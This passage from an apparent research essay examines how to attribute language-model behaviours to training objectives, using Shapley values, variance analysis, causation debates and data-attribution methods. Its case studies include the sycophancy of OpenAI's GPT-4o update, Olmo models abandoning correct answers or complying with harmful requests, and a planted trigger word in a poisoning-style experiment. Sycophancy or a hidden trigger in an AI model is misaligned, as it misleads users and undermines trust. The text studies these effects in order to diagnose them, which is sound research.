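| Joint necessity | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 45, 45 | +90 |
| Overdetermination | 0, 0 | 90, 90 | 45, 45 | −90 |

The Shapley value is 45 for each objective under both joint necessity and overdetermination, although their causal structures are opposite. Dropping objective A would eliminate the behaviour under joint necessity and leave it unchanged under overdetermination. A developer who read that A deserves half the credit might wrongly expect that dropping it would halve the behaviour.

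In both cases, A and B are interchangeable and the rate rises by 90 points, so any rule that gives interchangeable objectives equal shares, and whose shares add up to the total, must give 45 and 45. The interaction supplies the information missing from these shares. With two objectives, the Shapley value equals the addition effect plus half the interaction, or the removal effect minus half the interaction. A reader can therefore reconstruct all four rates from the shares, the interaction and the rate with neither objective, although it is simpler to report the four rates directly.

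The counterfactual test can mislead when a behaviour is overdetermined. If either of two objectives is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant. OpenAI's goblins may be an example, since the Nerdy reward and the later fine-tuning data could each have sustained them. Researchers can only detect this by removing the two both separately and together.

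Even a complete table covers only the alternatives tested. Ducky's documents and fine-tuning look equally necessary in the four runs without system prompts, but a system prompt could replace the fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues tested no substitute for the documents. The behaviour therefore needed both stages in those four runs, but it does not always need the fine-tuning.

### Analysing variance and analysing causes

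Geneticists met the same problem when they tried to divide human traits between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin 2006) is the classic criticism. Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both are bricklayers, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. If one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volumes of the two materials would be an absurd way to decide who contributed more. It is just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes.

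Researchers who accept this often ask instead how much of the *variation* in height between people is due to variation in their genes. They usually use the analysis of variance, which divides the variation among results into a part for each factor and a part for the interaction between them. The part for a factor depends on its main effect, which is the average result with the factor minus the average result without it. For two training objectives and an equal number of models in each of the four groups, the main effect of A equals its Shapley value, so Lewontin's criticism also applies to the Shapley value.

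In the additive case, the method attributes 80% of the variance to A and 20% to B, rather than two thirds and one third, because variance depends on squared differences. Under joint necessity, it attributes a third each to A, B and their interaction. Under overdetermination, the shares are the same, because squaring removes the sign of the interaction.

Lewontin's main objection is that such an analysis is local, meaning that its result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. The same is true of a population of models. In the joint-necessity case, suppose that half of all models have had fine-tuning A and 90% were trained on documents B, independently of each other. A then accounts for 82% of the variance and B for only 9%. If instead 90% have had the fine-tuning and half were trained on the documents, the two figures swap, even though the behaviour depends on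 the two stages in the same way in both populations.

In the extreme case, all the models were trained on the documents, and the fine-tuning accounts for all the variance. Similarly, Lewontin points out that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in a population, meaning that genes account for all the variation, and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. When a developer compares several versions of a chatbot built on the same base model, every systematic difference between them must come from later training, but the behaviour may still depend on something in the pretraining text.

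Eliminating one source of variation can also increase the total variance. In the joint-necessity case, when half the models go through each stage, independently of the other, the variance is about 1,519 squared percentage points. If every model reads the documents, so that the models differ only in fine-tuning, the variance rises to 2,025.

Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. In his fruit fly example, researchers measured how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves cross, so the strain that does best depends on the temperature. The equivalent for training is a table of how often the model shows the behaviour under each combination of objectives. Lewontin notes that researchers can't make such tables for complex human traits because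 they can't raise the same genotype in several environments. Developers can copy checkpoints, so their main obstacle is cost.

Lewontin allows one exception, for additive effects. Each factor then makes the same difference whatever the other factor is, so the particular mix in the population no longer matters. But he warns that finding a small interaction doesn't justify assuming additivity, since a study of a narrow range of conditions usually underestimates interactions. The abstract of *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) adds that the analysis of variance often misses interactions because it has much less statistical power to detect them than to detect main effects.

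If $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation between seeds and each of the four combinations has $n$ runs, the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the estimated main effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the estimated interaction. With $\sigma$ at 3 percentage points and three runs per combination, the main effect is uncertain by about 3.4 points either way and the interaction by about 6.8. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many runs. A developer who finds no significant interaction in these 12 runs therefore has little reason to assume that the effects are additive.

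Lewontin concludes that, for human genetics, geneticists should give up "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". That is too harsh for training if it means ignoring local effects altogether. A developer with one training pipeline may only want to know what would happen if they dropped one signal from it, and they can learn that from the removal effect even if the effect would differ in another pipeline. Lewontin's argument does rule out treating this local effect as the signal's general share of the credit.

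### When contributions can be compared

Sober, who drew the distinction between selection of and selection for, took up the problem in his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* (reprinted as Sober, 2010). He starts with a case in which dividing the credit makes sense. A particle accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force from mass and the electrical force from charge, so the question of which contributed more has a clear answer.

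Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, quotes Sober's conjecture that asking how much each cause contributed makes sense only if the causes are "commensurable in the way they produce their effects". Gravity and electricity meet this condition because both produce forces, but genes and environment have no such common unit. Sober imagined a world in which genes and environment each contributed a number of "height particles" to a plant, and claimed that we could then say how much of the height came from each.

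Northcott argues that a common unit is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing credit. He imagines two bolts of lightning that strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Neither has enough energy to start a reaction, but together they do. The bolts can be measured in the same unit, and one is larger, but Northcott denies that the larger one deserves more credit for the reaction, since neither would have produced any of it alone. He also imagines a man calling his small dog on a windy heath just as a gust blows it towards him. Calls and gusts have no common unit, but we can still ask how far each moved the dog.

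Northcott argues that what matters is whether the causes' effects are separable, which he tests by asking whether at least one cause could produce some of the effect without the other. Genes and environment fail this test for a plant's height because a plant needs both to grow at all. The lightning bolts also fail it.

Reward signals, like the lightning bolts, have a common unit, since training adds them up into one reward. For a single small update under the covariance identity, each signal also makes an additive contribution to the change in a behaviour, much as gravity and electricity each contribute to a particle's acceleration. But over a whole training run, a behaviour may appear only if the signals together outweigh something else, and then the common unit is no longer enough to divide the credit.

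Northcott's test works well for joint necessity but less well for overdetermination. When each objective alone produces the full 90%, their effects count as separable, and we can compare the objectives and find them equally strong. But if we credit each objective with what it produces alone, the shares add up to 180 points for a 90-point rise. Northcott's thesis is about comparing causes, so this is not an objection to it. Dividing a total between causes requires their effects to be additive as well as separable.

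He also distinguishes absolute from relative strength. Someone's brain and vocal cords are both necessary for speech, so neither is the stronger cause of it. But we can compare how much hoarseness and a stroke each impair speech, and a severe stroke may impair it far more. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask what share of a chatbot's politeness comes from pretraining as a whole, but we can ask how much difference it makes to swap one pretraining text for another, as Tice and colleagues did, and compare that with the effect of a specified change in fine-tuning.

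### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers doubt that one cause of a particular event can be *more* of a cause than another. Carolina Sartorio made the case in 2020 and summarises it in Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*. She argues that if causation came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, which would sometimes conflict with no principled way to choose between them. In her main example, two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version either bullet is enough to kill, and in the other the victim dies only because both hit. If a cause is stronger the closer it is to being necessary, each bullet contributes more when both are needed, but if it is stronger the closer it is to being sufficient, each contributes more when either would do.

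These are the cases of overdetermination and joint necessity again. The effect of removing an objective measures how necessary it was, and the effect of adding it alone measures how sufficient it was. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so it is the same for both versions of the shooting.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They accept that it is reasonable to hold one polluter more responsible than another, but think we can explain this by the amount of pollution each caused, without degrees of causation. Where the effect has no amount to divide, as with a death, they think we can explain differences in responsibility directly by whatever would have made one person more of a cause, such as how necessary their action was.

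Baron and colleagues use their own paper to show how such measures can conflict. They imagine that one author had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each comes first on a different measure, and Baron and colleagues see no sensible way to say which measure is the degree of causation.

They add that there is no satisfactory way to merge the measures into one overall ranking, based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' preferences. No method can combine every possible set of rankings into one while meeting three apparently reasonable conditions: if all the rankings place one cause above another, the overall ranking does too; the order of two causes does not depend on a third; and no single measure always decides the result.

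This last argument is less decisive for training than it may seem. Arrow's theorem applies when we know only how each measure ranks the candidates. Addition and removal effects are both measured in percentage points, so we can average them, as the Shapley value does for two objectives. But that average conceals the difference between joint necessity and overdetermination.

On the other side, Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, points out that ordinary thought relies heavily on such comparisons, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river. Joshua Goh replied to Sartorio in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*.

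The fullest recent defence of degrees of causation is *Degrees of Token Causality*, a 2026 conference paper by Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg. They argue that degrees of causation can be useful without a unique way to measure them. A system map of obesity lists 108 contributing factors, and a bare list that long does not help anyone decide where to intervene. Nutrition researchers have several competing scores for diet quality and still agree that a poor diet causes disease.

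They also review psychological experiments on whether people think of causation in degrees. Baron and colleagues suspect that people who call something "somewhat" a cause are expressing doubt about whether it was a cause at all. But in experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, some participants were completely confident that a factor was a weak cause. People's ratings also vary systematically with the causal structure. If winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as more of a cause because a six is less likely than heads. If either of two events would be enough, they rate the more probable one higher. This is good evidence that people think in degrees, but it also suggests that their ratings depend partly on how unusual a cause was. For the same reason, someone might blame a new reward signal more than an old one, even if the behaviour needed both equally.

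The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Baron and colleagues reject degrees of causation only for particular events, and find it plausible that one kind of cause can be stronger than another, as in "smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity". Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility. Claims about training can also concern either a particular event or a kind of cause. "The thumbs-up signal made this model flatter users" is about one training run, while an average over many seeds measures what such a signal usually does.

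Baron and colleagues' alternative, asking who caused more of the pollution, works for training only when the objectives' effects are additive. When the behaviour requires both objectives, A alone caused no part of the 90%. Both sides would accept a claim that specifies its measure, such as "removing A from this training lowers the rate by 90 points". Neither gives a reason to think "A deserves 50% of the credit" has a single meaning when the objectives interact.

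### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an early assessment a week after the release, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update on several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal. These included the new thumbs-up signal and candidate improvements to how the model used memory and more recent data.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that, after weighting, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 lower than a plain one, and the thumbs-up signal scores it 0.6 higher. The total is −0.4, so training makes flattery rarer. Suppose another change to the rewards also raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.6. Without the thumbs-up signal, this change also gives a total of −0.4. With both changes the total is +0.2, so training makes flattery more common. This is joint necessity, because removing either change would reverse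 the direction of training.

OpenAI does not explain how the primary signal lost influence. Other signals may have outweighed it, as in this calculation. Its effective weight may also have fallen, as happens under GRPO when an added signal increases the spread of the total reward. Either way, attributing the sycophancy to the thumbs-up signal alone would omit the other changes, and attributing it to the combination would not show how much each change contributed.

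The changes may also not have interacted at all. OpenAI says that each had looked beneficial alone, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The combined update's offline evaluations also generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Only some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Tests that missed sycophancy in the combined update could easily have missed it in a model with only one of the changes. The thumbs-up signal might have produced most of the sycophancy by itself, which would be closer to the additive case. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

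Restoring the previous model reduced sycophancy, but it reversed every change at once, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of the individual changes. OpenAI's post reports no run with a single change removed.

Dividing the credit is especially awkward when one signal reduces a behaviour. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of replies when trained with neither signal, 40% with the thumbs-up signal alone, 2% with the primary signal alone and 8% with both. The Shapley values are +18 points for the thumbs-up signal and −20 for the primary signal, which add up to the overall fall of 2 points. The primary signal's share of that fall would be 1,000%. It is more useful to report that adding the thumbs-up signal raises flattery from 2% to 8% with the primary signal present, and from 10% to 40% without it.

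To find out how the changes affected flattery in GPT-4o, OpenAI could start from the checkpoint before the update and train models with different combinations of them. The thumbs-up signal, the memory change and the newer data give eight combinations, including all three and none. Training each combination with three seeds would take 24 runs, and OpenAI would need to test the resulting models on prompts that invite flattery. Each further change would double the number of runs.

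## Estimating an objective's effect without retraining

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples or steps changed the model's behaviour. It uses the original training run, which avoids most of the computation that retraining would require, and researchers can then check a few of the estimates by retraining. Most of these methods attribute behaviour to examples, so they need adapting before they can attribute it to a training objective.

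### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $\theta$ is the finished model's weights, $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the example, and $f(\theta)$ is a number that measures the behaviour. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is a table of how the training loss curves as the weights change. The raised $\top$ means we multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results.

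The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Training on $z$ pushes the weights in the direction that lowers its loss, which is the opposite of its gradient. How far they move also depends on the rest of the data, because a weight moves less when changing it would raise the overall loss steeply. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian, accounts for this and converts the push into the resulting shift in the weights. The gradient of $f$ then converts that shift into a change in behaviour.

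Suppose a model has a single parameter, the example's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4, and $f$ rises by 3 for each unit increase in the parameter. The influence is $-3\times\tfrac14\times(-2)=1.5$. If the example is one of 1,000, removing it lowers its weight in the average loss by 1/1,000, so the formula predicts that $f$ will fall by 0.0015.

Researchers need an $f$ whose gradient they can compute, so they usually replace the behaviour's rate with a smoother measure. To study how often models decline unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues used the average log-probability of target answers to 300 such questions. This substitute is imperfect, because a model can become more likely to give those answers without declining more often in general. Researchers also need to approximate the Hessian, which has about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

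A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training has reached the weights that minimise the loss, and would reach the new minimum after the change. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says the assumptions behind influence functions rarely hold in modern deep learning. The LessWrong post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out* cites experiments in which the formula matched the effect of leaving out one example for linear regression, but not for a neural network.

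Luo and colleagues tested the predictions on four open-weight models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They selected the fine-tuning examples with the highest and lowest influence scores, usually 2.5% of the data at a time, and retrained each model with those examples deleted or counted twice. They kept the data in the same order so that reshuffling could not explain any difference. Deleting the highest-scoring examples should have made the models decline less often, and counting them twice should have had the opposite effect. The actual effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction.

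Rewriting the same examples worked far better. The models declined to answer more often when the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with responses declining to answer, and less often when the replacements were attempted answers. These changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one set of harmful prompts, a model's safety score was 0.79 after ordinary training and about 0.78 whenever influential examples were deleted or doubled. Rewriting the examples with the highest influence scores as refusals raised it to 0.88, and rewriting them as compliant answers lowered it to 0.33. But rewriting random examples as compliant answers lowered it to 0.35, so the drop on these prompts came mostly from the new answers and very little from the choice of examples.

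The success of rewriting shows that developers can use the influential examples to change a model. It does not show that those examples caused the original behaviour, because the new answers were not in the original training data. Deleting the examples is the more relevant test of what they originally did, and it had little effect.

### Following the training path

An influence function uses only the finished weights, whereas path-based methods follow the run update by update. Suppose a developer had left example $z$ out of the update at step $s$ and then continued with the same data. Deng and colleagues give the resulting change in the loss on a test example as approximately

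$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on that step's data, $\theta_T$ is the final weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The gradient on the right, multiplied by $\eta_s$, is how far the weights would have been from their actual values just after step $s$. Each factor in the brackets carries this difference through one later update. The gradient on the left converts what is left of it into a change in the test loss.

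With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later update multiplies the difference by 0.8, so only 11% of it remains after ten updates. If the loss instead curves downwards, with a curvature of −1, each update multiplies the difference by 1.1, so it is 2.6 times as large after ten updates and almost 14,000 times as large after a hundred. An early example can therefore have almost no effect on the final weight, or an effect far larger than its own update.

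The formula assumes that each update is the learning rate times the gradient. Developers almost always use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.33 with the original formula and 0.67 with the AdamW version. At a learning rate twelve times as high, the AdamW version reached only 0.28. Larger updates make each approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate more when more of the training run remains.

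A more exact approach is to calculate the derivative of the final behaviour through the whole training procedure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative a metagradient. It has one entry per training example, which measures how the behaviour responds to a tiny change in that example's weight. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, researchers add up the group's entries and reverse the sign, so a single metagradient gives predictions for every group. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) claim in *MAGIC* that such predictions are nearly exact. The derivative is exact for tiny changes, but removing an example is a larger change, so only retraining can show whether the prediction holds.

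### From examples to objectives

These formulas allow for removing examples but hold the objective fixed. The objective determines how each example changes the weights, so the same text can have a different effect under a different objective.

In reinforcement learning, a rollout's push is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by a number called its advantage, as Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, explains. Under GRPO, the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts for one prompt receive these invented scores, and correctness has a coefficient of 1:

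| Rollout | Correctness | Approval | Advantage if approval counts 0.5 | Advantage if approval counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.41 | +1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1.41 | −1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | +1 |

Training makes rollout A less likely with the lower coefficient and more likely with the higher one. Rollouts C and D have no effect with one coefficient and a substantial effect with the other. Finding that A contributed a lot to a model's flattery would therefore not show what the approval signal contributed.

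Deleting rollout A also differs from removing the approval signal. Deletion removes one rollout's contribution to the training updates and, under GRPO, changes the averages used to score the rest of its group. Removing the signal changes the contribution of almost every rollout in the run, and the model soon starts producing different rollouts as a result. A path-based estimate that keeps the recorded rollouts fixed misses that change in the rollouts.

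Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a real example from preference tuning in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. When they replaced DPO with more supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, the rate rose by less than half as much. Six other objectives that contrast preferred and rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO.

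Supervised fine-tuning leaves out the rejected responses, so comparing it with DPO changes the data as well as the objective. Swapping the labels keeps every response and changes only which one training favours. DPO gave a rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels swapped, on the part of the data where one model had written all the preferred responses and another had written all the rejected ones. A score based only on the texts could not have captured this difference, because the texts were the same in both cases.

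For a single update under plain gradient descent, dividing the push between reward signals is simple. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling and the penalty for drift, the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla J=\sum_k w_k\,g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the average score on signal $k$. In principle, a researcher could carry each signal's part through the later updates and obtain a path-based score for the signal.

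With AdamW, the effects of separate training signals don't simply add up, even within one step. At the first update, AdamW's running averages contain only the current gradient, so it divides that gradient by its own size and moves each weight by about the learning rate. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, and correctness and approval both push a weight upwards. Either signal alone would move the weight by about 0.001, and both together would also move it by about 0.001. GRPO causes a similar problem because its standard deviation depends on all the signals together.

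### The effect of a stage

To estimate the effect of skipping a stage without retraining, Zhang and colleagues developed what they call the Accountability Attribution Score.

The method starts by recording the state of training just before and just after a single update. The state consists of the weights and the optimizer's velocity, a running total of past gradients that helps determine the next update. The difference between the two states is exactly the update's immediate effect, since skipping the update would have left the state unchanged.

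They then carry this difference through all the later updates, much as in the formula of Deng and colleagues, but with extra terms for velocity and for weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The result, $E_t$, estimates how much update $t$ changed the final weights. Multiplying it by the gradient of a behaviour measure $\gamma$ gives the update's effect on the behaviour, and adding up these effects gives the score for stage $S$:

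$$\hat\tau_S=\sum_{t\in S}\nabla_\theta\gamma(\theta_K)^{\top}E_t,$$

where $\theta_K$ is the final weights. Because $E_t$ does not depend on the behaviour, researchers can compute it once and reuse it for any behaviour with a suitable measure. However, they need a full record of the training run, and the calculation is expensive for large models. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it can be scaled up to them.

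To test the score, they retrained models with one of three stages skipped. The correlations below compare estimated with actual effects across a sample of test examples:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

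Only the experiment on comments used a language model, a version of Google's Gemma 3. The stages differed in their data, not their objective, so even the best correlations only indirectly support using the method on objectives. A high correlation also shows only that the score identifies which test examples a stage affected most. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would be just as high, so these results do not show that the method can compare the total effects of different stages.

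In another test, Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and looked for those that taught a model to rely on a misleading cue, such as the association between blonde hair and gender in the photographs. Skipping the two stages with the highest scores for this cue reduced the model's average log-likelihood for it by 0.113, and skipping the stage with the lowest score raised it by 0.086. Both changes were in the direction the scores predicted.

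Zhang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error:

$$|\tau_S-\hat\tau_S|\le\tfrac12\,L_\gamma\,D_S^2\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-\min S)}.$$

$D_S$ is the total size of the stage's immediate effects on the state, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, and $\Lambda$ measures how strongly later updates can magnify a difference. $K-\min S$ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and $L_\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss and the behaviour measure. Doubling $D_S$ quadruples the limit, which also grows exponentially with the number of remaining updates. If $2\eta\Lambda$ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 2.7 with 1,000 updates left and 22,000 with 10,000 left.

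The actual error may be much smaller than the limit. But pretraining comes first and usually makes the largest changes to the weights, so the guarantee is weakest for claims that a behaviour came from pretraining. The correlations only partly fit this pattern. On the photographs and comments, the first stage had the lowest correlation, but on the X-rays the last stage did.

Adding up the effects of single updates also misses interactions. Suppose a behaviour needs both of two weights, $a$ and $b$, so we measure it by their product, $ab$. Both weights start at 0, and one update in a stage raises $a$ to 1 while another raises $b$ to 1. At the final weights, a small change in either weight changes $ab$ by the same amount as the weight, so each update scores 1 and the stage scores 2. But skipping the whole stage would reduce $ab$ by only 1.

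If either weight alone is enough to produce the behaviour, the measure could be $a+b-ab$, which also ends at 1. At the final weights, a small change in one weight makes no difference because the other is enough. Both updates therefore score 0, and so does the stage, even though skipping it would eliminate the behaviour. This is overdetermination within a single stage, and the previous example is joint necessity. The score is wrong in both cases because it adds up the effects of removing one update at a time.

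### How far the estimates reach

Exact metagradients could avoid the errors of earlier approximations, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that these too failed over a long training run. They trained models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on equal parts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, with the arithmetic presented as worked examples, single facts, verbal procedures and code. They scored each block of 512 training tokens for its effect on the loss on unseen problems. They then removed sets of blocks, retrained, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss.

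Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 updates, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update. This compounded to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the metagradient's size prevented this overflow, but the resulting scores did not usefully predict the results of retraining. Their correlations with those results were 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, neither clearly different from zero.

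The same method worked well over short periods. In four windows of 100 updates on the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, a window of 400 updates gave a correlation of −0.08. Lee and colleagues also changed the batch size, so the window's length may not be the only reason for the low correlation.

Even accurate rankings applied only to one run. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. A claim such as "This document taught the model to multiply" could therefore be true of one run and false of another with the same objective and data.

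Patterns among the four formats were more stable. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were similarly common among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. That average understated the importance of worked examples. When the researchers deleted them from a longer period of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which may explain part of the loss.

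### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested attribution mostly on fixed datasets, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text. In a single-author preprint, Nautiyal tested several gradient-based methods on a model with 1.5 billion weights. To know the right answer in advance, Nautiyal planted the behaviour of responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT".

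The model first learned the link from ten fine-tuning examples and was then trained for 1,000 GRPO updates. During the first 200 updates, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without such rollouts lowered the behaviour's rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

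Across three seeds, the best targeted method placed the boosted rollouts among its top choices more than four times as often as chance. But a control that ranked training steps by gradient size, using no information about the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds.

This is because, in GRPO, a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward has zero advantages and contributes nothing to the update. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so it created larger gradients in the early steps. The methods had found when the model was learning, but not which rollouts taught it the behaviour. Among the early steps where learning took place, every method did about as well as chance. They could not have done much better on this part of the test, because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all the rollouts in that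 step.

Nautiyal then measured a separate gradient for each of a set of newly generated responses, since the training logs had not kept the original text. After a correction for each response's probability under the model, the gradient's direction helped identify responses with the planted word on two seeds but not on the third. On one of those two seeds, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 (chance is 0.5) with a fresh sample from the same checkpoint. Gradients of the planted word alone gave more consistent results, which suggests averaging over a long response can hide the relevant part.

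The final rate of the planted behaviour also varied, with the three models producing QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts despite identical settings. Even a perfect explanation of the first run would therefore be a poor guide to how strongly the same reward affects another run.

One nonsense word in one small model cannot show that attribution fails for reinforcement learning in general. A habit such as flattery might leave a clearer signal, or a weaker one. But ranking by gradient size is a control that takes little compute, and without it, researchers may mistake periods of rapid learning for the source of a behaviour.

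### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Many tests of attribution involve no retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and counted how many each method found. Their own method compares a model's internal values, and the gradients of those values, on training examples and on a harmful response. On three models, 97% to 99% of its 250 top-ranked examples were planted harmful examples, compared with 10% to 23% for influence functions. But harmful examples resemble harmful responses, so a method can find them by similarity without estimating how the model would behave had it not been trained on them.

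Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a similar comparison and then checked it by retraining. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which after DPO complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Before DPO, it had almost always refused these requests.

The researchers ran a harmful response and a harmless one through the model from before DPO, and recorded the difference in its internal values. Averaging this difference over 150 prompts gave a direction for the behaviour. They calculated a similar direction for each of the 378,341 preference pairs by subtracting the internal values for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. The pairs whose directions best matched the behaviour's were the suspected causes. Without any removals, the harmful response rate was 7.6%, and removing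 pairs before retraining changed it as follows:

| Pairs removed | At random | By a gradient method | By a language-model judge | By internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Xiao and Aranguri's ranking reduced the behaviour by 63% at best. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. Their margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the random removals produced rates from 6.7% to 8.2%. Small differences between the methods may therefore be noise, but the drop from 7.6% to 2.9% is too large to dismiss as noise.

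In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels on 30,000 pairs reduced the rate by 78%, to 1.7%, although swapping the same number at random also reduced it, to 5.0%. Blaming DPO for the flaw would be misleading, because the same objective produced far less of it with better labels.

Blank and colleagues tried the same method on the sycophancy that appeared in Olmo 3 during DPO. This time, removing as many as 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs did not reduce it. The data contained no clear examples of the behaviour to remove. Users made factual corrections in only 11 conversations, typically asking the model to update its answer with facts it had missed. The preferred responses were also no more agreeable overall than the rejected ones. The researchers used another method to select the 25,000 pairs most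 likely to teach sycophancy, but training on them with Olmo's usual settings had the same effect as training on 25,000 random pairs.

A poor ranking could explain why filtering failed, but the data were also highly redundant. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full level of sycophancy, so a developer could randomly discard more than 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. Because the effect is overdetermined, removing any one pair would make almost no difference. The sum of these small effects could be close to zero, even though DPO on the whole dataset raised the sycophancy rate by 20 percentage points.

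Blank and colleagues found the cause by comparing the models that had written the responses. A developer who looked only for individual examples to blame could have missed it. In half of the Olmo data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. The researchers then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and only one form of sycophancy.

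## Tracing the cause inside the network

Comparing the models that wrote Olmo 3's preference data showed where the model's sycophancy came from, but not what DPO changed in the network to produce it. To show that an objective acts through a known mechanism, researchers also have to examine the network's internal values, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a token.

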